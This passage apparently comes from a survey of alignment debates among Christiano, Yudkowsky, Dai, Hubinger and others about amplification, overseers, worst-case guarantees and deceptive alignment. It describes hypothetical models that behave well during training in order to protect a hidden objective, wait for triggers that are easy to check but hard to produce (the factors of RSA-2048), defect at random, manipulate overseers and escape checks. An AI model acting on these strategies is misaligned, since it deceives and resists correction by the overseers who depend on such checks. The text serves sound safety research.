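Wei Dai raised a related difficulty in the same discussion. Christiano's overseer is itself a trained system that performs well on average. It could judge almost every possible agent correctly but misjudge the one that the developers are about to use, leading them to deploy a malign agent. Dai suggested that the scheme also needed a guarantee that the overseer can detect any violation in a whole class of future agents.

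Christiano replied that average performance is enough if developers choose the right average. They would make "try to verify that the current agent is benign" about half of the overseer's tasks, so an overseer that kept failing on the current agent would have a bad average. The overseer would have to find an input on which the agent behaves malignly, and it could do this well most of the time without being reliable in the worst case itself.

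This would avoid an endless chain in which every checker needs its own worst-case guarantee. But Dai pointed out that the agent changes during training, so an overseer that judges 99 per cent of the versions correctly could still miss a malign one. Christiano proposed freezing a version that seemed good and spending much longer certifying it. He thought developers would have to make each step robust to the agent's internal randomness anyway, for instance by combining several models.

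Dai also asked how anyone would know that a model can learn the checking task. Christiano answered that whoever designs a worst-case method must argue that it does not make the overseer's job too hard. Without that requirement, he wrote, the worst case would not be frightening, because adversarial training would probably work. A search that finds nothing is evidence that the agent is benign only if there is such an argument, and Christiano did not yet have one. If the overseer could not do the checking task, he said, nobody could train a certifiably benign model and the situation would be hopeless anyway.

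### The odds each side gave

Yudkowsky also objected that strange recursive schemes were unlikely to work on the first try with only about six months of extra work and without much more computing power than a reckless competitor would use. Christiano replied that they did not have to work on the first try, because developers could experiment for years on smaller systems whose failures would not be catastrophic.

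He compared alignment to a cryptography library. Programmers need time to get the library working, and the first few attempts to scale it up expose mistakes. After that, they can respond to faster computers by raising the security settings without changing the algorithms. He wanted alignment methods to scale the same way, so that keeping them up to date would take little effort compared with building more capable AI.

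Christiano gave more than a one-in-three chance that alignment belongs to the class of tasks that scale well, and he took Yudkowsky to be more than 90 per cent confident that it does not. Christiano's own figure is a lower bound and does not commit him to thinking success more likely than failure. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether a substantial chance of success justified pursuing the approach. Christiano also took seriously the possibility that alignment would always need improvised work, and he was interested in institutions that could keep such work going.

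### Can the catastrophe be split off from the task?

The margin reply assumes that avoiding catastrophe is a limited requirement that developers can add to an otherwise ordinary task. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI, doubted this. Suppose people want an AI to help substantially with a large problem, such as preventing nuclear war. They can divide the work into many small decisions and take votes among copies of the AI, which helps if the copies make independent mistakes. But if the copies share a faulty model of the world, they can all go wrong together. Taylor argued that in such work, avoiding catastrophe is part of all the AI's reasoning.

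She put a general form of the objection into mathematics. Let π be the agent's policy, which gives a probability for each action a after each observation o. Let p be a distribution over observations, f a bounded score for performance and c a bounded measure of catastrophe. Christiano's two aims, good average performance and no catastrophes, then amount to making

V(π) = E[ f(o, a) ] − max c(o, π(o))

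as large as possible. The average is over observations drawn from p and actions drawn from π(o), and the maximum is over all possible observations. Taylor saw no good argument that, for whatever people really want from an agent, someone can easily find p, f and c such that an agent that does well on V also does nearly as well at what they want.

One of her cases was an AI made up of several copies that must meet at the same point. Suppose two copies, which see different things and cannot communicate, must each go to the north station or the south station, and they succeed if they choose the same one. Neither choice is catastrophic on its own, so the second term contributes nothing. The first term scores each copy's choice separately, giving N₁ or S₁ for the first copy and N₂ or S₂ for the second. The two successes score N₁ + N₂ and S₁ + S₂, and the two failures score N₁ + S₂ and S₁ + N₂.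 The successes have the same combined total as the failures, so no choice of scores can rank both successes above both failures. The designer can decide in advance that both copies should go north, but then the designer has done the coordinating, and V gives a lower score to copies that sensibly meet in the south.

In a more familiar case, an agent writing a program types each character correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Its average score per character is nearly perfect, but a 1,000-character program will be free of errors only about 37 per cent of the time. Once the program contains one fatal mistake, further mistakes hardly matter. Taylor did not think scoring whole episodes would solve the problem, because episodes must be short enough for someone to judge one at a time, and the value of each still depends on the others.

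Christiano conceded part of this. He agreed that catastrophe avoidance does not make up for scoring decisions separately. Its purpose is to stop a few decisions from becoming far more important than the rest, and he granted that it cannot do even that in every case. His schemes mostly leave the other difficulties to the overseer, who can score each decision by its marginal effect and penalise the first programming mistake more heavily. An agent can still get stuck. If a prize requires three correct steps and the agent has taken none, one correct step earns nothing. He also accepted that his methods would not produce the best possible policy by the overseer's values. He was trying to exclude a class of failures that he regarded as failures of alignment, and he considered predictability, like skill at chess, a separate problem.

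For a guarantee of benignness, that last distinction greatly weakens Taylor's examples. Two copies that go to different stations have failed benignly, and so has an agent that types a wrong character. Her nuclear example is harder to dismiss, because an agent with enough influence to prevent a war has to take actions with very large effects, and some of the useful ones may look much like the ruinous ones. A wide margin could then exclude the actions people wanted it to take. Christiano's property is easy only for tasks where useful actions are well separated from catastrophic ones, or where the overseer can use the agent's reasoning to tell them apart.

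### The dispute in 2022 and since

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. He said he was not demanding provable alignment and would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. So he was no longer objecting only that a worst-case guarantee was out of reach. He restated the older arguments more generally, arguing that training a system on a loss function does not make it aim to minimize that loss, that corrigibility runs against the way capable agents reason, and that people cannot check the plans of an AI smarter than they are. He also shared Christiano's worry about training against the tools that detect bad thoughts.

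Christiano's response later that month listed agreements as well as disagreements. He thought Yudkowsky moved too easily from saying that developers must succeed on the first critical try to saying that they cannot learn from earlier failures. He also thought Yudkowsky treated the lack of an obvious solution as if it showed that nobody could find one in time. He argued from experience in research and development that verifying a good idea is much easier than producing one. That argument is fair for a proof or an engineering design that reviewers can study at leisure, but it is weaker for an agent's behaviour on inputs nobody has seen, where the reviewer has to establish that harmful behaviour is absent.

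That summer Christiano also argued with Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, about what language models had shown. Christiano thought their progress made Yudkowsky's 2018 doubts about useful and safe imitation look much worse. Soares replied that a weak AI may pass many tests of good behaviour, but that this gave him little confidence in a later AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano complained that events cannot support a view that predicts nothing unusual until the end, and that each advance in models that explain their plans should count at least somewhat against it. Soares conceded a little on this and offered a prediction, saying he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter without help.

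Coding systems have advanced a lot since 2018, which counts against Soares's expectations about capability. This progress is much weaker evidence about certification, because a working program is evidence of capability, and the 2018 dispute was about whether anyone could rule out malign behavior in the worst case. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their side in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them and do not get the goals they train for.

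## 2018 to 2019: does benignness survive amplification?

The kind of checker Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about must be more capable than the agent it checks, and must stay ahead as agents improve. Christiano planned to make overseers and agents more capable together. In an early essay, *Approval directed agents*, he described a person, Hugh, who rates the actions of an AI system, Arthur, and suggested that Arthur could later oversee its more powerful successor. If each overseer's benignness carried over to the system it oversaw, developers could get from a weak system to a very strong one without aligning a superintelligence from scratch.

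In a 2017 exchange on Facebook, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a large enough black box would kill the people who used it. But he argued that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the gap between the smartest aligned system available and the one in training would always be small. He wanted alignment to be an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every later step preserves.

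### The base case and the inductive step

Let H be a person and A₀ a weak agent. The plan repeats two operations:

Bₙ = Amplify(H, Aₙ)

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Bₙ)

Bₙ is the slow amplified system, and Aₙ₊₁ is the fast model distilled from it, with Bₙ as its overseer.

The base case requires A₀ to be benign. Christiano expected A₀ to be a subhuman system, similar in kind to those of the time, that people could oversee directly. Buck Shlegeris, trying to state Yudkowsky's view, doubted this would work. He suggested that the systems of 2017 were too weak to help with amplification, and that any learner strong enough to help would also be strong enough for unaligned optimisers to form inside it. The worry about weakness has not held up well, since language models can now split a question into parts and answer them, but the worry about hidden optimisers does not depend on what such models can do.

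The inductive step starts from the assumption that Aₙ is benign. Three things then have to follow:

1. Bₙ is benign, although it consists of thousands of calls to Aₙ.
2. Bₙ is capable enough to judge Aₙ₊₁.
3. Training under Bₙ's oversight produces an Aₙ₊₁ that is benign on every input it may meet, including those that never came up in training.

The requirement that Bₙ be more capable than Aₙ₊₁ can fail even though Aₙ₊₁ learns by copying Bₙ. Bₙ is at least as capable as the behaviour it sets as a target, but a trained model can turn out better than its target in some respects.

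### Benign parts and a malign whole

Yudkowsky's main objection in his 2018 critique was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols to produce fluent answers in Chinese. Searle concluded that the room understands nothing, but Yudkowsky argued that the whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. That person cannot make the room order the food they like. Similarly, if good people each operate one small part of a computer and none of them knows what it is computing, their goodness has no effect on the result. Letting them break the rules would not help, because they could not tell when to break them.

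Christiano had described something similar in conversation, with people who each live for a single day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole picture. Yudkowsky challenged him to explain how copies of an agent could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method for training neural networks, if each copy ran for one day, started out knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by evening. He saw two possibilities. The copies might never invent it, or they might unknowingly run an algorithm that understands calculus when they do not. In the second case, the algorithm's aims would determine what the system did. An algorithm that searched for whatever won the copies' approval would probably learn to manipulate them.

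Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, and that he was not arguing that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. His plan was to start with agents that do no problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no problematic optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out an unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if people can gain capability without doing so. He thought this depended on how far cognitive work can be broken into parts. He wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then run the experiment.

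Such a pressure can arise in the case of the lawyer with the 300-page contract. When she has an assistant summarise pages and compare clauses, nothing in the process searches for a way to influence her. But if she asks for a thousand draft arguments and keeps the one that convinces her most, the process becomes a search for whatever persuades her. Some of the drafts chosen this way will be sound, and others will persuade her only because of weaknesses in her judgment, even if every copy of the assistant wrote honestly.

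In the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano conceded that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that a person who carries out a long computation by hand can produce an unaligned computation. He argued that people inside the amplified system therefore have to ask the right questions. They should never ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast, only for the fastest corrigible way, or for a method together with its advantages and drawbacks. If a chain of reasoning leads to "make sure this person can't stop me", whoever is following it should notice that the step is bad.

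This answers Yudkowsky only if someone can see the bad step. In the toast example it appears in words, but when a computation is spread over a million small messages, perhaps no single message contains it, and then nobody in the system can object. Christiano did not claim to have ruled this out. He hoped to preserve alignment inductively but said the argument was not trivial. If it failed as it stood, he could strengthen the invariant or change the structure of amplification.

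Both men used Go programs to test their intuitions. AlphaGo Zero improved by repeatedly training a network to imitate the better moves it found with the help of search. Christiano thought this greatly weakened doubts about feasibility. Yudkowsky replied that such a program keeps playing to win because every game ends with a formal result, which comes from outside the program. He gave the example of a network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. If developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, and continue from there with no score from real games, he argued, the system can only drift towards whatever the original would have settled on. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected that people who thought for long enough would reach good enough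 answers.

### Copies that are not exact

Distillation raises a separate difficulty. Yudkowsky trusted exact imitation, but training produces inexact copies. He did not know how quickly the guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse, which depends on the kind of error. A copy that behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower would be nearly as safe as the original. If the copy's outputs are only numerically close to his, Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear quickly against a clever adversary. A copy that human judges cannot tell from a person could still have any flaw those judges cannot detect.

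Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar cannot distinguish from his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that faithfully imitated people would therefore probably be more capable than they are, and developers would need to trust it before they could use it to build something trustworthy. If they already had a method for making such an AI trustworthy, he asked, why not use it to align a powerful AI directly?

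Christiano did not rely on exact copies. He wanted imitations that "mess up all over the place" but do no problematic optimisation, so that being much less intelligent than the original would not make them malign. On this view, the size of an error matters much less than whether anything in the copy is directing it towards a goal.

Christiano had earlier proposed a way to deal with untrustworthy imitators. Developers would train a million predictors of human behaviour, diverse enough that at least one aimed only to predict faithfully. Whenever the predictions differed, the developers would consult a real person and discard the predictors that were wrong. Even a predictor that waited years to cheat would disagree with the faithful one when it did, which would trigger this check.

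Running a million predictors instead of one makes the system about a million times slower. Yudkowsky also worried about the number of human answers needed. A predictor that inserts chosen messages with a total probability of one in a million must take that probability from its honest predictions. Each genuine human answer then multiplies its odds, relative to the faithful predictor, by 1 − 10⁻⁶. After a million answers, the odds have fallen by a factor of only about 2.7. The factor is about 1,100 after seven million answers and about 1.2 million after 14 million, which is enough to deal with a million suspect predictors that all deviate in different ways. At one day per answer, 14 million answers would take about 38,000 years of human thought. Yudkowsky suspected that the scheme might need this much for every bad predictor.

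Christiano thought that cleverer mathematics could limit the number of answers needed to a small, fixed number per bad predictor. But he agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and said that even a tenfold one would almost certainly be too much. He had listed tricks for representing a large ensemble without running every member, but by the time he answered Yudkowsky in 2018 he had become pessimistic about them, partly because he doubted that a million predictors would be enough. He turned to the worst-case methods in his February essay, which all rely on the overseer's ability to recognise a malign agent.

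### Dai's third guarantee

In the discussion of Alex Zhu's FAQ that summer, Dai examined whether the induction's assumptions ensure that the overseer can notice incorrigible optimisation in the next agent. Christiano's scheme offered a performance guarantee, that each agent does well on average over its tasks, and a control guarantee, that it never optimises for incorrigible ends, whatever the input. Even if Bₙ satisfies both, distillation may introduce some obscure incorrigible optimisation into Aₙ₊₁, and neither guarantee ensures that Bₙ will notice it. The performance guarantee allows Bₙ to miss rare cases, and the control guarantee covers only what Bₙ itself does.

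Dai concluded that the induction needs a third guarantee. Let C be the class of all the agents that later rounds will produce. Then Bₙ must be able to detect

- any violation of the control guarantee by an agent in C, and
- any violation of this third guarantee by an agent in C.

Without the second item, a successor could be benign but a poor inspector. It would pass Bₙ's inspection and then fail to notice when its own successor went wrong.

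Christiano answered that an overseer who misjudged only the real agent would perform badly on average, since checking that agent made up about half of the overseer's work. He explained that if the overseer's search for a malign input fails 10 per cent of the time, then 10 per cent of the tests fail, but this does not mean the agent can misbehave on 10 per cent of inputs. He called this the "magic" he wanted from a solution to robustness, which would turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one.

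The argument relies heavily on repeated searches. If each search independently finds an existing malign input with probability 0.9, six searches will all miss it only once in a million times. Freezing the agent, as Christiano proposed, makes such repetition possible. But the calculation holds only if the searches are independent. If the overseer lacks a concept it needs to recognise the failure, every search will miss it for the same reason.

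### What a regret bound can promise

For a reason to expect that the overseer would learn its checking task, Christiano pointed Dai to the regret bounds he had also invoked against Yudkowsky's squiggles. When the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, a typical bound has the form

regret ≤ 2√(K · T · ln N),

where T is the number of decisions, N the number of rules in the class that the learner is measured against, and K a measure of how many options the learner has to try before it gets a useful signal.

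Dai first took K and N to be the same number. A neural network can represent exponentially many rules, so the bound seemed to require exponentially many training examples. Christiano answered that the size of the class, N, appears only inside the logarithm. If N is 2^1000, its natural logarithm is about 693. With K equal to 10, the bound allows an average loss of about 0.17 per decision over a million decisions and about 0.017 over a hundred million. Christiano hoped to keep K small by having the amplified overseer demonstrate good answers, so the learner would not have to discover them by chance. He added that developers could check whether learning was working in practice, so they did not need a proof for this part.

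But a bound on total errors doesn't limit when they happen. Dai observed that if a learner has made 1,000 fewer errors than its bound permits, it can get the next 1,000 questions wrong and still satisfy the bound. He wondered whether developers could make the learner use up most of its permitted errors during training. Christiano called this extremely infeasible, because developers would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake, which is the problem they started with. He accepted that 1,000 bad results in a row were possible, but said developers could guarantee one good result by running the check 1,001 times, and that these runs would still be a tiny part of the training.

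This is a fair answer for a check that developers can repeat in the laboratory, but it does not help once the agent is acting in the world. Dai asked what would happen if the remaining errors came after deployment, when AI systems might act much faster than people could correct them. Christiano agreed that this could happen, as it could with any machine learning system. He was fairly optimistic that the lower-level agents could learn enough from people to work on any kind of input, at least if the process broke every question down into very simple ones. He thought it more likely than not that people's part could shrink to such small questions or disappear, if amplification worked at all.

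Regret also counts only errors that somebody scores. When an overseer searches a malign agent and finds nothing, the result looks the same as a correct search of a benign agent. Christiano's training procedure would pick some of the small steps in each search at random and have the amplified overseer grade them. This catches careless steps, but a kind of failure that the grader can't recognise still gets full marks. So the regret argument works only if checking an agent breaks down into steps that the overseer can learn and grade. Christiano thought his approach was unlikely to get stuck on learning theory. His best guess was that half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about amplification and the other half about whether anything like gradient descent could give a worst-case guarantee.

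### Twenty rounds

An amplification step that rarely fails may still be too unreliable when developers repeat it many times. If each of 20 rounds independently preserves benignness with probability 0.99, all 20 do so with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. Raising the per-round probability to 0.999 gives about 0.98.

But the rounds would not be independent, because they would share a training method, a type of network and a set of inspection tools, and every overseer would have learned from the one before. Shared faults can make the product an underestimate of the chain's chance of success. For example, if the method has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that ruins every round and otherwise works perfectly, each round succeeds with probability 0.99, and so does the whole chain.

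Shared blind spots undermine the estimate for each round. Suppose every round introduces one malign flaw and developers run three checks, each of which catches 90 per cent of flaws. If the checks fail independently, one flaw in 1,000 gets past all three, and a chain of 20 rounds succeeds with probability 0.98. If all three checks miss the same tenth of flaws, the chain's chance of success falls to about 0.12. Developers could not tell which situation they were in from the records of a single check. Even 19 good rounds would not show that the twentieth was safe if the blind spot mattered only once agents became capable enough to exploit it.

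The multiplication also assumes that an error is permanent, which Christiano disputed. In *Corrigibility*, he argued that an agent with slightly wrong preferences can still know that its overseer would want them corrected, and would build successors accordingly. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. He concluded that his inductive argument should have been about corrigibility rather than benignness, because corrigibility can survive small errors in its definition.

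Repair can limit gradual drift. If every round adds one unit of error and nobody corrects it, 20 rounds produce 20 units. If each agent removes half of the error it inherits before adding its own unit, the total stays below 2. But an error that destroys an agent's willingness to be corrected also stops the repairs. Christiano acknowledged that some changes that are small in the space of possible minds would have this effect, and he hoped to design agents for which such changes were unlikely.

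Another participant in the 2018 discussion suspected that the broad basin consisted of agents that seem corrigible until they can turn on their overseers. An overseer could not tell these agents from corrigible ones by watching them repair themselves, since an agent waiting for its chance would also accept corrections. In 2018 nobody had tested whether AI systems would repair flaws in other models, but researchers have since begun to test this.

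### An overseer who sees only small pieces

Christiano also had to protect the human at the bottom of the system. A person who reads long, strange material may be manipulated by it or make a terrible mistake. He proposed breaking tasks down until the person faced only short, common queries, perhaps the billion most common. Developers could then test the person's behaviour on those queries fairly thoroughly, which would strengthen the base case.

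*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that showing overseers only small pieces of a task takes away knowledge the scheme depends on. Dai compared the overseer to a translator, who can't access much of what they know by introspection and uses it only when reading a whole sentence in context. That knowledge is lost if separate people translate single words. Being helpful and keeping a user in control likewise require an intuitive model of the user, so an overseer who sees only fragments will take requests too literally and overlook ambiguities. An amplified system could try to learn the missing skills from other people, but it would face the same choice between showing them large pieces of material, which might corrupt them, and small pieces, which would lose most of their knowledge.

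Christiano replied that most of the resulting errors were failures of competence. If a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks a bank because it does not know that the user would object, it has made a bad mistake without being incorrigible. It would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. Incorrigibility requires an active effort to avoid correction, so he thought developers had a better chance of preventing it. He agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities. He wanted a core that, as it grew, did no incorrigible optimisation and became better at modelling people.

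Dai acknowledged that he had been using "corrigibility" in a different sense, so many of his examples no longer count as evidence of malign failure. He also argued that people who act only on tiny inputs and follow careful instructions are serving as "human transistors" for an algorithm that somebody has already written, and asked why the algorithm shouldn't be run on a computer instead. Christiano answered that the algorithm might be exponentially slow, that amplification could produce a fast approximation to it, and that people working on small inputs would be more flexible than hand-written code.

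Another commenter described the resulting trade-off, in which overseers who receive plenty of information may be competent but vulnerable to bad optimisation, while those who receive very little may be safe but too limited to be useful. He was unsure whether any amount in between would make them both safe and competent enough. Christiano called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

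### What exactly is preserved?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 critique that the invariant itself, "preserve alignment", is not a valid concept, because almost every system is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence which messages people send. Let Tₙ be the tasks that Aₙ performs and Pₙ the policies open to it. Armstrong was willing to believe that if Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ with Pₙ, developers could make Aₙ₊₁ aligned on the same tasks with the same policies. But they want Aₙ₊₁ to do more, so they need it to be aligned on Tₙ₊₁ with Pₙ₊₁, and nothing in the previous round covers the new tasks and policies.

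This is a good reason to specify the class of inputs again in every round. It is a weaker objection to benignness than to alignment in Armstrong's sense. Armstrong wanted an agent to know whether a task was good for people, which can depend on context the agent lacks. An agent can be benign without knowing this, as long as it does not work against its overseer. But new powers give it new ways to work against its overseer, which earlier checks do not cover.

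Armstrong also described how harmful optimisation could arise unnoticed. Suppose H gives several copies of Aₙ the same problem and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then favours whatever wins H's approval fastest. He thought that after a few rounds the agents would be extremely good at manipulating H, and H would have to rely on those agents to discover the problem. If H looked for corrupted agents, the process would favour agents that appeared uncorrupted. He admitted that developers could easily patch his examples but doubted that such patches would ever show that no problems remained.

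Dai pointed out that Armstrong had left out corrigibility. Armstrong responded in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires someone to work out human values first, and that this becomes more important as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. In a comment on the essay, Christiano agreed that nobody had yet precisely defined a useful concept of corrigibility, and that there was no training regime he believed would ensure it. The induction therefore lacked an exact statement of its invariant and a known way to establish it for the first agent.

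Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designs modelled on the brain, later rejected amplification and distillation as a dead end in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), because he thought the resulting systems would be too weak to matter much. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem from the FrontierMath benchmark, and suspected that the arguments for weakness also implied false conclusions.

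Byrnes still wanted to rescue the idea of an agent that acts on its overseer's approval. An agent that maximises a person's future approval has a reason to brainwash them. If the agent instead judges each plan by what the person would think of it now, brainwashing scores badly. He saw something similar in people who take pride in their honesty. They will not trick someone they admire into thinking them honest, because they can imagine how that person would see the trick.

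An AI that considers billions of plans has to judge them with a learned model of its overseer, and Byrnes had no solution for cases in which the model and the real overseer disagree. A commenter added that if the approval the model predicts diverges from what is good, no feedback corrects it. Christiano's chain was supposed to supply that feedback by having a stronger overseer check each new agent.

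## 2019 to 2021: describing dangerous inputs instead of finding them

Each overseer in Christiano's chain has to find out what is wrong with the next agent, and until 2018 that mostly meant searching for an input on which the agent fails. Christiano's 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees* described an agent that defeats every such search. The agent picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as finding the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and behaves well until a solution appears in its input. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and nobody has published its factors.

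The agent only has to check the factors, but an adversary who wants to trigger the failure has to find them first, and there are more than 10^300 primes of roughly the right size. Even an adversary who understands the agent well enough to know what would trigger the failure may be unable to write that input down. But someone may eventually find the factors with a better algorithm or a large quantum computer and post them online, where a deployed agent could read them. The agent benefits here because checking an answer is easier than finding one, an advantage the overseer had in the 2018 dispute.

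Christiano called the example silly, but it illustrates a general pattern, which Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, discussed in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). An agent can make its bad behaviour depend on any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. It might wait for a date in 2030, or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. The adversary can prove that a triggering input exists for RSA-2048, because the number is known to be composite, but it cannot prove that one exists for the Riemann hypothesis.

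### Why an agent might wait

An agent would have a reason to wait for such a signal if it were deceptively aligned, a term that Hubinger and four co-authors introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a trained model that is itself an optimiser, like Yudkowsky's "daemon", with an objective that may differ from the one training rewards. If the model knows what training rewards and that training will change it when it scores badly, it can protect its own objective by acting as if it shared the rewarded one.

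Their toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and developers can modify the robot only after the first two. If it goes to B during training, the developers change its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. With m episodes after training, waiting gives m visits to B instead of one, so the robot gains more from deception when deployment is longer.

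The argument has three conditions. The model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters, since waiting would gain nothing for an objective limited to the current episode. The model must represent, at least roughly, what training selects for. It must also predict that the threat of modification will end, either because training stops or because of something the model does. The factors of RSA-2048 would be good evidence that training had ended, since the developers could not have produced them.

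The example assumes the robot's objective and gives it full knowledge of the rules of its situation, so it shows what such a model would have reason to do, but not that training produces such models. Hubinger and his co-authors argue that training might, because many unintended objectives do well in training and some are simpler than the intended one. Adversarial training could in principle remove these simpler objectives by finding, for each one, a situation in which it conflicts with the intended objective. But if it takes k bits to write down the intended objective, there are about 2^k shorter descriptions to rule out, or about a billion for 30 bits. Even if this worked, the model might learn what training rewards before training had corrected its objective, and could start deceiving its developers before the correction happened.

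A deceptive model that cannot tell training from deployment could still defect at random, and it would succeed if its first defection came after training. Hubinger calculated that if the model defects at the rate most likely to succeed and gets through n steps of training, it defects during m steps of deployment with probability m/(m + n). With a million training steps, this probability is about 1 per cent for 10,000 deployment steps and about 99.9 per cent for a billion.

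### From inputs to descriptions

Christiano responded to the RSA agent problem by making the adversary's job easier. The adversary only has to describe a dangerous input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input. The overseer then judges what the agent would do on inputs that fit the description.

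He wanted pseudo-inputs to meet two conditions. It should be easy enough for a good agent to behave acceptably on all of them, and easy for the adversary to come up with one on which a bad agent misbehaves. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because every agent fails on those by definition. "Acceptable" here means roughly what "benign" has meant so far.

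Hubinger turned the proposal into a formula. Let M be the agent and Amp(M) an amplified overseer built from calls to M. A description α works as a test that an input x either passes or fails, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. The adversary asks Amp(M) for a description on which M is particularly likely to recommend an unacceptable action. The agent's penalty is then

penalty(M) = P[ α(x) ] · P[ C(M, x) given α(x) ], with x drawn from deployment.

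Amp(M) estimates the probability that an input fits the description and the probability that the agent misbehaves on such an input. Because the first probability gives little weight to far-fetched situations, Hubinger thought developers would no longer need to be so careful about which descriptions they allow.

To apply this to the RSA agent, let x be everything the agent encounters during deployment. Suppose the overseer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the factors ever reach the agent. It examines the agent, finds the mechanism that looks for the factors, and is 95 per cent sure that the agent would misbehave if it received them. The penalty is 0.001 × 0.95, or 0.00095. If the developers' limit is one in a million, the agent fails, and they can train against the mechanism even though nobody has factored the number.

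A benign agent with no such mechanism has to pass the same test. It is just as likely to encounter the factors, so its penalty falls below one in a million only if the overseer is more than 99.9 per cent sure that it would behave well on seeing them. If the overseer cannot interpret the agent clearly and sees a 1 per cent chance that it would misbehave, the penalty is one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit.

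### The difficulty moves to the overseer

The adversary no longer has to factor anything, but either it or the overseer still has to do the hard part. The penalty for one description can't exceed the agent's total probability of failure, and it equals that total only if the description covers every failure. Hubinger allows the description "an input on which M behaves unacceptably", which covers every failure and takes no effort to find. But the overseer then has to work out the whole probability of failure without the adversary's help.

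The overseer cannot estimate this by running the agent on examples, because it cannot produce an input that contains the factors. Hubinger replied that a condition the agent does not know about and cannot test for should not affect what the agent does. The overseer therefore only has to consider conditions that do affect what the agent does, and an amplified version of the agent should know about all of those.

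This works best against an agent that already has a plan. One commenter observed that such an agent has in a sense already proposed the dangerous situation to itself, so an adversary that can see inside the agent may only need to copy that situation. An agent that is not deceptive now, but would become so with more time to think or more knowledge of its circumstances, has no plan to copy, so the overseer would have to predict where its reasoning would lead. Hubinger listed this among the hard cases.

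The scheme also relies on the agent to oversee itself, because Amp(M) consists of calls to M. If M is already malign, its amplified version may be malign too. Hubinger suggested building the overseer from an older version that the developers still trust. Suppose an agent needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can fool this overseer. Developers could stop after 999 steps and have the overseer search for the point at which unacceptable behaviour first appeared, which takes about ten checks if they halve the range each time. They would then go back to just before that point and retrain. The method depends on knowing how many steps are safe, and Hubinger did not explain how to find out.

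Hubinger thought the overseer's uncertainty would help it catch bad agents. An overseer that is unsure by default will reject any agent that isn't transparent enough to remove its doubt, so a bad agent can't pass just by avoiding suspicion. Good agents must also remove that doubt, so the approach requires an agent that is useful, not too hard to find, and transparent enough to convince the overseer that it is acceptable. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition. He concluded that the approach had little chance without transparency methods that could meet it, and that the overseer would need to know more about the agent than the agent knows about itself.

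He sketched two ways to do this. Developers could try to build a system with separate parts for its model of the world, its search procedure and its objective. The overseer would then check that the objective is aligned and that the other parts favour no particular set of values. Alternatively, developers could train only a model of the world, with no objective, and let people consult it when making decisions.

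Shah was excited about adversarial training and transparency but sceptical of plans that divide future models into these parts, since he guessed that many kinds of intelligent thinking do not divide so neatly. He was still happy for researchers to study such models for insight. Hubinger replied that the division was a minor part of the essay. Shah then withdrew his comment from his newsletter because he could not say clearly what felt wrong. His doubt still applies to the version in which the overseer inspects an objective, since a network may not store its objective in any one place.

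Another commenter feared that training on the penalty would teach the agent merely to look acceptable, much as Christiano had warned about training away visible failures. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the penalty has to work only before the agent becomes deceptive. Until then, training might overfit to a flawed signal, but the agent wouldn't be trying to trick anyone, and he thought overfitting was solvable. He hoped to enforce an easily checked property that rules out deception, such as myopia, which means that the agent cares only about its current step. A myopic agent would have no objective that extends across changes to its parameters, so it would have no reason to wait.

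### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

To estimate what an agent would do in a situation nobody can create, an overseer has to rely on long arguments about the agent's internals. One proposal for judging such arguments is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human. In recursive debate, one debater divides a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a question that the human can answer directly. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem with this method, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present an argument with a flaw that neither debater can find.

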